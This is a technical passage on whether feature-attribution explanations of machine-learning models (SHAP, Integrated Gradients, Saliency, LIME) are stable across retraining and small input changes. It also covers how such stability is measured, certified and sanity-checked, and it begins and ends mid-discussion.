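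This derivation assumes that the two features are interchangeable, but not that they are correlated. Two independent features with equal effects would also swap ranks from one finite training sample to another. Correlation makes the gap between their estimated weights vary more. In a linear regression with n rows, noise variance σ² and correlation ρ between the two features, the difference between the estimated weights has a variance of at least 2σ² / [n(1 − ρ)]. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.98 multiplies this bound by 50, and the added variance can reverse the order of features whose true effects differ noticeably.

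Correlated features can still have a stable order if one is clearly more important. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much, and Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs. The claim in their abstract that ranking correlated features "reduces to a coin flip" therefore holds only when the features are also nearly equal in importance. It is unclear how close they must be, because two of the paper's simulations give different results. At ρ = 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the true effects, the order flips 48% of the time in one simulation and never in the other.

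One can give up any of the three properties. Without stability, each model has its own ranking, which may change when the model is retrained. Without faithfulness, one can fix the ranking in advance, but for interchangeable features it will contradict half the models. Without completeness, one can report a tie, which Caraker and colleagues prefer.

Stability is an odd property to require of an explanation of one model. A stable ranking must be the same for models that use the features differently, so it cannot discriminate between them. Faithfulness means only that the ranking agrees with the importance scores, which may not match what the model uses. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that SHAP describes any single model badly.

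### How often the order changes

The main experiments use the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 cases and 30 features, many of which measure nearly the same thing. Caraker and colleagues call a pair of features unstable if the order of the two features differs between models more than 10% of the time, compared with about 50% for random ordering.

| What changed between attributions | Explained models | Unstable pairs, out of 435 |
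|---|---|---|
| Seed, training rows and test rows | 50 boosted-tree models | 162 (37%) |
| Seed only | 50 boosted-tree models | 102 (23%) |
| Trained network | 20 neural networks | 380 (87%) |
| KernelSHAP background of 50 rows | 1 neural network | 47 (11%) |
| KernelSHAP background of 200 rows | 1 neural network | 18 (4%) |

Caraker and colleagues warn that most of their runs split the data into training and test rows differently for each seed. The 37% may therefore be too high, because it mixes differences between models with differences between the cases used to compute importance. With the test set fixed, the figure was 23%. They conclude that randomness in the models explains about 63% of the instability (102/162).

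That conclusion needs more evidence, because the second experiment fixed both the training rows and the test rows, and either change may have made the 60 pairs stable. A run with different training rows and one shared test set would help to separate the two effects. Another experiment came close to this. It held the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, and 45 pairs were unstable. In its companion run, which varied only the random subsampling inside the tree-building program, 67 were. That is well below the 102 from a similar set-up, so the exact counts depend on details of the experiment.

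The instability occurs mostly where the theory predicts. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, swapped order 48% of the time, while "mean area" and "mean concave points", which have a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, swapped 2% of the time. The theory is less accurate about the size of the effect. For boosted trees, it predicts that the feature chosen first will receive 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of its correlated partners, or about 10 times at ρ = 0.95. The measured ratio of split counts, which stand in for importance in the theory, was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth.

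A survey of 77 public datasets found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 52 (68%). Caraker and colleagues call this a lower bound because 20 models per dataset are too few to detect every unstable pair. But small samples also produce false positives. Caraker and colleagues calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold in 7.5% of samples. If a dataset had 20 such pairs that varied independently, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79%. This may partly explain why instability appeared in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

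Other measures suggest more stability. On elite football data, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports a mean rank correlation between seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. Even when the correlation is high, some pairs of features can change order between seeds, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of 30 features lowers the correlation only to 0.9996. Such a swap barely affects the general pattern, but it matters to someone who acts only on the top feature.

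### Averaging over an ensemble

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains M models from different seeds and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them. If the models are independent, this divides the variance of the score by M. For two features whose average scores differ by Δ, the probability of ranking them in the wrong order is roughly Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in a single model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

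On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. The features worst perimeter and worst area were harder to separate. Their flip rate was 45% with either one or ten models and 30% with 25. It reached zero with 50, but only 50 models existed, so every ensemble of that size probably contained the same ones. The formula predicts that the order would still be wrong about 14% of the time with 50 models, and that about 120 would be needed to bring this down to 5%.

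Averages from a finite ensemble almost never tie exactly, so DASH uses a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the mean difference in importance between two features by its standard error and treat the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. A tie shows only that the ensemble was too small to separate the features. With enough models, even a trivial difference will raise the ratio above 1.96.

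The average describes the training procedure, not the deployed model. In the example of identical features, suppose a bank deploys the model with weights (1, 0), while the average over many seeds is (0.5, 0.5). An applicant who reads the average may try to improve x₂ alone, which can't affect the bank's decision. Conversely, a scientist who wants to know which measurements can predict a disease might wrongly conclude from one model's weights of (1, 0) that x₂ is useless.

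Caraker and colleagues tested DASH on 10,000 simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income. Across 25 models, the top reason for rejection depended on the model for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants. DASH gave every applicant a stable top reason, and Caraker and colleagues recommend it for the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. But one particular model rejected the applicant, and the top feature in DASH's average may have had little effect on that model's decision. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend showing its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

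The mismatch disappears if the ensemble itself makes the decisions. Black and colleagues use an ensemble that predicts by majority vote and abstains when the vote is too close. With ten models, it abstained on 1% to 5% of cases in most of their experiments, and ensembling roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures. This requires training and running ten models instead of one.

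IG and Shapley values are linear in the model, so averaging their signed scores over an ensemble gives the same result as explaining one model that averages the members' outputs. DASH takes absolute values before averaging, which breaks this equivalence. For example, two linear models might give a pair of identical features weights of (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). At the input (1, 1), their average absolute scores are (1, 1), while the averaged model has scores of (0.5, 0.5).

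### Training models that stay alike

Earlier work tried to change how models are trained rather than how they are explained. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), Meyer, Ley and colleagues studied how explanations change when a lender or hospital retrains its model on updated data. Because Black and colleagues had found that attributions change with the seed, Meyer and colleagues used the same initial weights in each comparison. Their results therefore apply to changes in the data, not the seed.

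They first bound how far the weights θ can move:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L · d / γ) + C

Here d is the distance between the old and new data, L limits how fast the first model's output changes with its input, C is a small constant, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Meyer and colleagues then show that the average change in the gradient is at most the movement of the weights times a factor. For a network with one hidden layer, this factor grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function. The theory assumes a locally quadratic loss with a single minimum, and they use it to predict the direction of effects, not their exact size.

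The predictions held in experiments with small networks on three tabular datasets. On life-expectancy data, the average change in the gradient after retraining fell from 0.295 without weight decay to 0.003 with the strongest setting. Some of that fall may be because weight decay makes the gradients smaller. But stronger weight decay also increased the overlap between top features, which a change of scale can't explain. Smoother activation functions also helped.

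On loan applications with slightly noisier training data, retrained models agreed on the identity and sign of 55% of the top five features under Saliency, 66% under LIME, 70% under KernelSHAP and 94% under SmoothGrad. Meyer and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad is steadier because it averages gradients over a neighbourhood of the input. Averaging would reduce sensitivity to small differences between models, whether or not those differences matter to the user.

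The example of identical features shows why weight decay can also make attributions more consistent across seeds. Adding a penalty γ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss leaves only one best solution, in which the two weights are equal, so training from any seed ends at the same model. The attributions then agree because the models are the same, although the explainer hasn't improved.

### When the explainer is at fault

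Retrained models may really use different features, in which case an accurate explainer should give different scores. Unstable attributions therefore don't by themselves show that the explainer is unreliable. Hwang and colleagues distinguish changes in the model from instability in the explainer by separating retraining from reruns on a fixed model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how this creates a problem for users, since even a perfectly faithful attribution depends on which model training happened to produce. Three controls help locate the cause of a difference.

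The first is to explain every model on the same test cases, with the same baseline or background data and for the same output. Otherwise, differences in these choices may change the attributions, as the fall from 37% to 23% suggests.

Rerunning the explainer on the same network measures how much of the spread comes from the explainer's own sampling. In the breast cancer experiment, changing the background sample for one network made 11% of feature pairs unstable, or 4% with a larger sample, compared with 87% when the network changed. Worst perimeter and worst area never changed places in the reruns, but their order flipped 40% of the time between networks. If these networks also had different training and test rows, as the general warning implies, the 87% overstates the effect of the seed alone, though sampling noise still can't account for most of it.

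*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis on models of online students, applied the same control to counterfactual explanations, which are based on changes to the input that would alter the prediction. Feature scores varied widely across five networks trained from different seeds. They varied much less across five runs of the explainer on one network, and hardly at all on two of the courses.

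The remaining control is to check whether the models behave alike. Equal accuracy is too weak a test, and the theorem of Black and colleagues shows that equal labels are too. Even identical outputs on every row of data may not be enough. The models with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) agree wherever x₁ = x₂, but if x₁ drops from 1 to 0 while x₂ stays at 1, the first model's output falls by 0.7 and the second's by 0.2. These drops equal the models' attributions for x₁, so the explainer has correctly detected a difference that no accuracy test on the original data could find.

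That difference matters if x₁ can change without x₂ changing. An applicant may be able to raise their income without changing their other financial details, so the separate scores are useful. If the two columns are copies of one measurement, the difference affects only inputs that will never occur, and it makes more sense to report their combined score. That score is 1 for every model with w₁ + w₂ = 1, so it is stable across seeds without averaging.

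The explainer is clearly at fault when two models compute the same function and still receive different attributions. Saliency, IG and exact Shapley values can't fail in this way, because they depend only on the function, but DeepSHAP can, because it works through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two networks:

A(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

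B(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

Networks A and B have the same output for every input. At input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, while DeepSHAP's layer-by-layer rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B.

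## Perturbing the input slightly

To measure input stability, a tester keeps the trained model fixed, changes the input slightly and computes the attribution again. Two loan applicants whose incomes differ by one pound should presumably get much the same explanation. The tester chooses how far to move the input and how to measure the change in the attribution, and these choices can reverse the ranking of two explainers.

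### The largest ratio and the largest change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure based on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. If φ(x) is the attribution at input x and z is a nearby input, their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖ / ‖z − x‖, over all z within a distance ε of x

A low value means a stable attribution. For categorical data, such as COMPAS, tiny changes make little sense, so the measure compares x only with real test cases within ε of it. The measure is still in use, for example in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025).

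Finding the maximum requires a search, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limited to 200 evaluations for most explainers and 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. A short search can miss the worst nearby point, so it tends to understate the true maximum.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

S(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖, over all z within a distance r of x

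Max-sensitivity can never exceed r times the Lipschitz estimate for the same neighbourhood of radius r. It stays finite as long as the scores are bounded, while the Lipschitz ratio can be infinite for gradients in a ReLU network. Randomly sampling nearby points also gives a reasonable estimate of max-sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explainer that returns the same scores for every input gets a perfect zero on both measures.

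### A step across the bend

The two-feature network from earlier, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1), bends along the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1. The output is 0 at (0.33, 0.33), just before the bend, and 0.02 at (0.34, 0.34), just beyond it. The two points are 0.0141 apart.

Saliency changes from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The length of that change is √5, or about 2.24, which is 158 per unit of input movement.

For IG with baseline (0, 0), only the last 2% of the path to (0.34, 0.34) lies beyond the bend. The average gradient is therefore about (0.039, 0.020), and multiplying by 0.34 gives an attribution of (0.013, 0.007). At (0.33, 0.33), IG is (0, 0). The change in attribution has length 0.0149, which is 1.05 times the length of the change in input.

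A search for the worst nearby point would find a ratio higher than 158 for Saliency. The bend is only 0.0045 from (0.33, 0.33) at its closest, so points just across it give ratios close to 500. Starting ten times closer raises this to 5,000, and the ratio grows without limit as the starting point approaches the bend. Saliency's max-sensitivity is 2.24 however close the starting point is, provided the radius is large enough to reach the bend, and zero otherwise.

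Saliency's scores are unstable here, but they accurately describe the local function, whose slope changes from (0, 0) to (2, 1). IG is steady because it measures amounts of output, and there is only 0.02 to divide among the features.

Still, neither gradient accurately predicts how the output changes across the bend. The gradient at (0.33, 0.33) predicts no change for a move to (0.34, 0.34), and the gradient at (0.34, 0.34) predicts a fall of 0.03 for the move back. The actual difference is 0.02. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if an attribution changes much faster than the model's output around some input, it must predict the output's changes badly at some point nearby.

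Whether that matters depends on the user's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model may want an exact trace of what influenced this output, including influences that disappear when the input changes slightly. They argue that the explanation may have to be more robust than the model itself for someone who wants to learn about the thing being modelled, because that person needs to know which features the model relies on consistently.

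The ranking of the two explainers reverses away from the bend. At (1, 1), Saliency doesn't change for any move shorter than 0.89, while the Lipschitz estimate for IG is about 1.8 in a small neighbourhood. The average over a test set therefore depends on how many inputs lie near a bend.

Real networks have many bends, and the gap between explainers is much smaller than in the example. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues report a max-sensitivity of 0.86 for plain gradients and 0.77 for IG without its final multiplication by the input. Multiplying both by the input lowers the figures to 0.56 and 0.47, compared with 0.35 for KernelSHAP. A likely reason for the small gap is that moving the input also moves the path that IG averages over, and in a large network the path then crosses other bends.

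### Relative measures

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's estimates depend on the features' units, although they describe the estimates as unitless. Switching a feature from kilograms to grams divides its Saliency score by 1,000 and multiplies distances along that feature by 1,000, so its ratio falls by a factor of a million. IG scores don't depend on the unit, so the ratio for IG falls by a factor of 1,000.

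Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, replace absolute changes with percentage changes, so that they can compare explainers whose scores have very different sizes. Relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(z)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖(x − z) / x‖, c)

The divisions inside the norms are done feature by feature, c is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero, and z ranges over perturbed inputs that the model assigns to the same class as x. A high value means instability, despite the name.

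They define two variants with the same numerator. Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in a hidden layer's activity. Relative output stability divides by the absolute change, rather than the percentage change, in the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities.

If the model processes x and z differently, a faithful attribution should differ too, but a measure that divides only by the distance between the inputs penalizes the explainer for this. The variants are meant to address that problem. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with a small network trained on a toy dataset called circles, where some perturbed points keep their predicted class although their hidden activity looks more like that of the other class.

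The example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. The table covers the step from (0.34, 0.34) back to (0.33, 0.33), using Euclidean norms.

| Measure for this one step | Saliency | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attribution | 2.24 | 0.015 |
| Change per unit of input movement | 158 | 1.05 |
| Relative to input | 34 | 34 |
| Relative to hidden activity | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Relative to output | 71 | 71 |

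Saliency and IG both fall to zero, a 100% change in every score, so they are equally unstable by all three relative measures, even though one explainer's scores fell by about 150 times as much as the other's. The hidden unit's input goes from 0.02 to −0.01, a change of 150%, so both attributions look steady relative to hidden activity. If the step is reversed, the starting scores are zero and all three relative measures are undefined.

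Percentage change exaggerates small differences in scores near zero. If an attribution goes from (1, 0.001) to (1, 0.003), the percentage change is 200%, whereas doubling the first score would give only 100%. In an image, pixels with almost no effect on the output can therefore dominate the result. The coefficient of variation has the same weakness.

Dividing by the input makes the result depend on where a feature's scale has its zero. A rise of one degree from 1°C is a change of 100%, but the same rise in kelvins is a change of 0.4%. Many pipelines standardize features to have an average of zero, which puts a typical case close to zero. Ordinary noise then counts as a large percentage change in the input, and the attribution looks very stable. Relative output stability also depends on scale. Multiplying all the logits by ten divides the measure by ten, even though every predicted class and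 every percentage change in the attribution stays the same.

Agarwal and colleagues also derive an upper bound on relative input stability from relative representation stability, and report that no measurement violated it. However, the last step of the derivation inverts a ratio. It multiplies by the size of the hidden activity over the size of the input, but the preceding line implies the reverse. In the example, the published bound is 0.09, but the actual relative input stability is 34. Correcting the ratio gives a bound of 51, which holds.

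The size of the perturbation affects all of these measures. From (0.33, 0.33), Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each feature lands beyond the bend 46% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.001, it does so about four times in a million, so Saliency would almost certainly appear perfectly stable in a test with 50 perturbations. The shape of the neighbourhood also matters. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defined theirs as a ball of radius 0.1, but for convenience they searched a box in which each feature could move by up to 0.1. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the corners of that box are 2.8 from the centre.

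### Comparisons between explainers

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that every explainer they tried on MNIST was unstable. LIME was the least stable, which they attributed to its use of whole patches of the image. They also searched for a small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would alter its Saliency map as much as possible. A ResNet image classifier gave the original a probability of 0.7308 and the altered version 0.7307. People could hardly tell the two photographs apart, but the maps were very different.

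They concluded overall that methods such as LIME and SHAP, which query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than gradient methods. Part of that difference may be rerun noise, which becomes large when divided by a very short distance. In the two-feature example, two runs of five-draw GradientSHAP at inputs near (1, 1) typically differ by 0.67. If the inputs are 0.0141 apart, the ratio is 47, compared with less than 2 for IG.

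Agarwal and colleagues compared six explainers and a control that assigned random scores, using the German Credit, COMPAS and Adult income datasets. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They then took 100 test cases per dataset, generated 50 perturbed copies of each, and computed all three relative measures. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable relative to hidden activity and to output, by an average of 12.7%. It is unclear whether that percentage refers to the raw values or to the logarithms they plot.

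Two of the settings make the ranking less conclusive. SHAP used 500 random samples and LIME 1,000, so their scores include variation between runs on the same input. SmoothGrad averaged over noise of the same nominal size as the test's perturbations, 0.05, so its averages at neighbouring inputs drew on overlapping regions. Larger perturbations might have reduced SmoothGrad's lead.

Later benchmarks tend to report several measures together. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), for instance, includes the local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and all three relative measures. Reporting several is safer than choosing one, because the measures can give completely conflicting results for a single step in a two-feature network.

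### Perturbations chosen to mislead

Some of the earliest evidence of instability came from deliberate attempts to cause it. Yeh and colleagues report that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, greatly altered an image's saliency explanation with changes too slight for people to notice. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the explanation match an arbitrary target picture while the network's probabilities for all the classes stayed approximately the same.

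Dombrowski and colleagues trace the effect to curvature. A network's output can stay constant along a surface in input space while the direction of its gradient changes sharply. They derive an upper bound on how much the explanation can change between two inputs on such a surface. The bound grows with the curvature and with the distance between the inputs along the surface. In the two-feature network, all of the curvature is at the bend.

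These results show that bad directions exist, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary noise points in one. An image with thousands of pixels can be changed in thousands of independent directions, and an attacker needs only one bad one. A hospital worried about slight differences between scanners should care more about typical changes, while a regulator who suspects a company of disguising its model's reasons needs to know the worst case.

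Much of the later work sought explainers or models that guarantee a limit on how much attributions change when the input changes slightly. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a Lipschitz bound for SmoothGrad and for a variant of LIME. The bound rises with the model's largest gradient, falls as the averaging noise gets wider, and does not depend on the number of features. Sarpong and Commey still list adversarial manipulation among the common failures of attribution methods.

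### Model, explainer or decision boundary

A large change in the attribution can come from the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers of the same two-dimensional data. The explanations were steady for a linear classifier but varied a lot between neighbouring points for a neural network. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that, for SHAP and several other explainers, explanations have a guaranteed minimum level of robustness if the model is likely to be smooth around its inputs. Stable explanations don't imply a smooth model, however, since a constant attribution is stable for any model.

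Jumps in the attributions can also come from the explainer, through random sampling or a design such as LIME's patches. Reporting only the top five features adds another source of jumps, because a tiny change in score can push a feature off the list.

Attributions may also change because the input has crossed a decision boundary. Software often explains the class with the highest score. If a small change raises an applicant's probability of default from 49% to 51%, the explained class switches from "repays" to "defaults". Because the two probabilities add up to one, this switch reverses the sign of every signed attribution. Explaining the same class before and after the change removes this effect. Agarwal and colleagues avoid it by discarding perturbations that change the predicted class.

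Boundaries inside a class are harder. Suppose a lender's model takes savings into account only for applicants who earn less than £20,000. Applicants with incomes of £19,990 and £20,010 may both be accepted, but savings helped only the first. An accurate attribution has to change abruptly between them, and a smoother one would wrongly give savings some credit for the second applicant's acceptance. If the threshold arose by chance from a few training cases, the abrupt change is still correct and exposes a fault in the model.

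Reruns and a fixed output help locate the cause here, as they do with retrained models. The tester can then evaluate the model at several points between x and z. If there is a real threshold between them, the model behaves one way before it and another way after it. If the gradient keeps switching back and forth, the model is rough throughout the region, and an attribution at any one point there is a poor guide to attributions at nearby points.

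### Guarantees about adding features

Some papers use "stability" for a different property. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, select a set of features, such as the top quarter by SHAP score, and blank out the rest of the input. They call the explanation stable if the model's predicted class stays the same whichever of the blanked-out features are restored. In one example, the model classifies the selected parts of a photograph as "goldfish", but restoring a single extra patch changes the prediction to "axolotl".

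Here the attribution stays fixed and the prediction may change, whereas input stability concerns changes in the attribution itself. The two are independent. An explainer that selects the same pixels in every image has perfect input stability, but adding one patch to its selection could still change the predicted class. An explainer can also achieve this kind of stability trivially, by selecting every feature.

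Checking the property directly is impractical. Xue and colleagues divide each image into 64 patches, so if 16 are selected, there are 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, ways to add some of the others. They therefore guarantee a weaker property, that the predicted class stays the same when any r features are added, and they change the model to make the proof possible.

Their method, multiplicative smoothing, keeps each feature with probability λ, blanks out the others, and averages the classifier's outputs over many such random masks. An additional feature can affect only the masks that keep it, which are a share λ of the total, so it can change the probability of any class by at most λ. In the worst case, each added feature lowers the leading class by λ and raises the runner-up by λ. The prediction is therefore safe for up to

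r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

added features, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities when the model sees only the selected features. The same formula, with the probabilities for the full image, gives the number of unselected features that one can remove from it without changing the class.

If p₁ − p₂ is 0.6 and λ is 1/8, then r is 2.4, so the guarantee covers any two extra patches out of the 64. The gap between the probabilities can't exceed 1, so λ has to be 1/2 or less for the guarantee to cover even one extra feature. Computing an exact average over independent masks would require 2⁶⁴ masks, but Xue and colleagues construct linked masks that give an exact result with 64.

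Lowering λ reduces accuracy because the classifier sees less of each input. In tests by Xue and colleagues, accuracy dropped more for ResNet50, a convolutional network, than for the two transformers. The guarantees are also conservative. When they searched for additions or removals that would change the predicted class on 250 images, the class often stayed the same even with as much as half of the input changed.

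Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask how often the prediction survives instead of whether it always does. Their stability rate is the probability that the class stays the same when one adds a randomly chosen set of up to r features. They estimate it by trying N random sets, and the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

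N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

Using 150 sets keeps the error to at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, however many features the input has. The method works on the original classifier without smoothing it.

Jin and colleagues also offer a version for the stricter property, hard stability, which means that no set changes the class. If 22 random sets all leave the class unchanged, one can be 90% confident that at most 10% of the possible sets would change it. They call this certifying hard stability, but sampling can't establish hard stability unless it covers every set.

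The radius r is the maximum number of patches added, which can be well above the typical number. In the image experiments, each picture had 196 patches and the explanation selected 49, leaving 147 to add. At r = 10, about 93% of the possible sets contain exactly ten patches, so the rate describes additions of about that size. At r = 100, the average random set adds only about 74 patches, because most subsets of the 147 are around that size, and raising r further has almost no effect.

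On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than IG and another gradient-based method, and all four did better than random selections. On about 10,600 short social-media texts, the differences between explainers mostly disappeared. A selection of patches is more informative if the model's predicted class stays the same when more of the picture is added. But these stability rates don't measure whether LIME or SHAP would choose similar patches for a slightly different picture.

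Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They explain this by splitting the model's output into a part for each combination of features, which contributes only when all of those features are present. Smoothing multiplies the part for a combination of k features by λᵏ. With λ = 0.5, the effect of a single feature falls by half, and an effect that requires three features together falls to an eighth. The smoothed classifier is more stable partly because it has lost most of its interactions between features, so an explanation of it may leave out interactions the original model relied on.

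## Tests of whether an attribution discriminates

An explainer can ignore the model and return the input itself as the attribution, φ(x) = x. It makes no random draws, so its attributions stay the same when it is rerun, and they also stay the same when the model is retrained. Any change in the input changes the attribution by the same amount, so its local Lipschitz estimate is 1 everywhere, which is better than the 1.8 for IG near (1, 1) in the two-feature example. For a photograph of a bird, the attribution is a clear picture of the bird, which a user might find convincing, but it would be the same for a good classifier, a bad one or an untrained one.

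Stability tests can't catch this, because they reward an attribution for staying the same. A test of discriminative power changes something that ought to matter and checks whether the attribution changes too. There are four common things to change:

- the model's weights, by replacing them with random values
- the training labels, by shuffling them and training a new model
- the explained output, by asking about another class or, for a reinforcement-learning agent, another action
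- the decisive evidence, by moving it or removing it from the input

### Randomizing the weights

The best-known test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The tester randomizes some of a model's trained weights, explains the same input again, and compares the new attribution with the original. In the cascading form, the tester works down from the output layer, randomizing one more layer at each step until no trained weights are left. In the independent form, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were.

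Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade in 17 stages on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also tested smaller networks on pictures of digits and clothes. They tested Saliency, IG, SmoothGrad, the gradient multiplied by the input, and three explainers designed for image networks. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided GradCAM multiplies the other two. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or GradientSHAP.

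| Explainer | Weights randomized from the output down | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Map changes strongly, ending as a noisy edge map | Map changes substantially |
| IG, gradient × input | Outline of the object stays, signs are scrambled | Outline stays, signs change |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map breaks into less connected regions |
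| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
| Guided GradCAM | Almost no change | Not described |

Guided Backpropagation failed most clearly. For an X-ray of a child's hand, it produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate bone age and a network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

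IG is harder to classify. Its maps still showed the bird after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but with signs kept the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), described the explanations of random and trained networks as visually and quantitatively similar. Sundararajan and Taly's reply, *A Note about* (2018), showed an IG map for each stage of randomization, with the sum of its raw scores printed underneath. Because of completeness, that sum approximates the difference in the network's output between the image and a black baseline. Readers can't recover this difference from the maps in *Sanity Checks*, because Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each one to run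 from −1 to 1.

### Why the input shows through

Integrated Gradients multiplies the path-averaged gradient by the input minus the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is zero at every black pixel, so those pixels score zero whatever the model's weights are, and the attribution map partly reproduces the input image.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black and the rest are white. Multiply the image by two independent sets of random numbers, which stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. The black pixels score zero in both maps, and the white pixels get unrelated scores. If z is the share of black pixels, the rank correlation of the absolute scores is about

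3z / [3z + (1 − z)²]

which is 0.98 at z = 0.8. Both maps put all the white pixels above all the black ones, and that accounts for nearly the whole correlation. With signs kept, a white pixel is as likely to rank below the black ones as above them, and the correlation is about zero. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real images and random vectors, and they too found that the input's structure dominates, especially in images with a lot of black.

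The same happens in a linear model, where IG and interventional Shapley values are both wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the weights are random, Saliency returns white noise, while IG and SHAP return a noisy copy of the input. (The derivation in *Sanity Checks* has an extra factor of ½, which would break completeness but doesn't affect this point.) GradientSHAP gives wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the average baseline, so its maps partly reflect how the input differs from that average.

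Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also blame multiplication by the input when maps look similar regardless of the model's weights. They found that conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

The imprint is correct, because a pixel that equals the baseline can't have contributed to the change from the baseline and should score zero in any network. This fits Sarpong and Commey's view that sanity-check failures come from the assumptions built into each method. But it is an error to read the zeros as a finding about the model, and a tester can avoid it by keeping the signs and comparing only the pixels that differ from the baseline. In the example above, the correlation among the white pixels alone is zero.

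Saliency has no such factor, but in convolutional networks its maps can still trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analyze a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the nearby positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform region, the ReLU is active everywhere or nowhere, so all the pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, it is active at some positions and not at others, so the gradient changes. This happens with a random filter as well as a trained one.

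### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then computed attributions on the same test images for this network and for one trained on the true labels.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that a network trained on shuffled labels should learn nothing meaningful, so its attributions should not highlight the parts of the input that matter for the original task. This criterion is too strict for images of digits. To memorize a wrong label for each image, the network has to tell the images apart, and they differ only in their strokes. An accurate attribution may therefore cover the strokes both in this network and in one trained on the true labels. The scores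 should still differ, particularly in sign, since strokes that count towards "7" in one network may count against it in the other.

The test also needs a control, because a new training seed alone can change the attributions. Shuffling has an effect of its own only if it changes them more than a new seed does.

### Explaining another class

A test of class sensitivity needs no new model. The tester explains one input twice, for two different outputs, with the same baseline. Suppose a model's scores for two classes are

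f_a = 3x₁ + x₂ and f_b = 3x₁ − x₂

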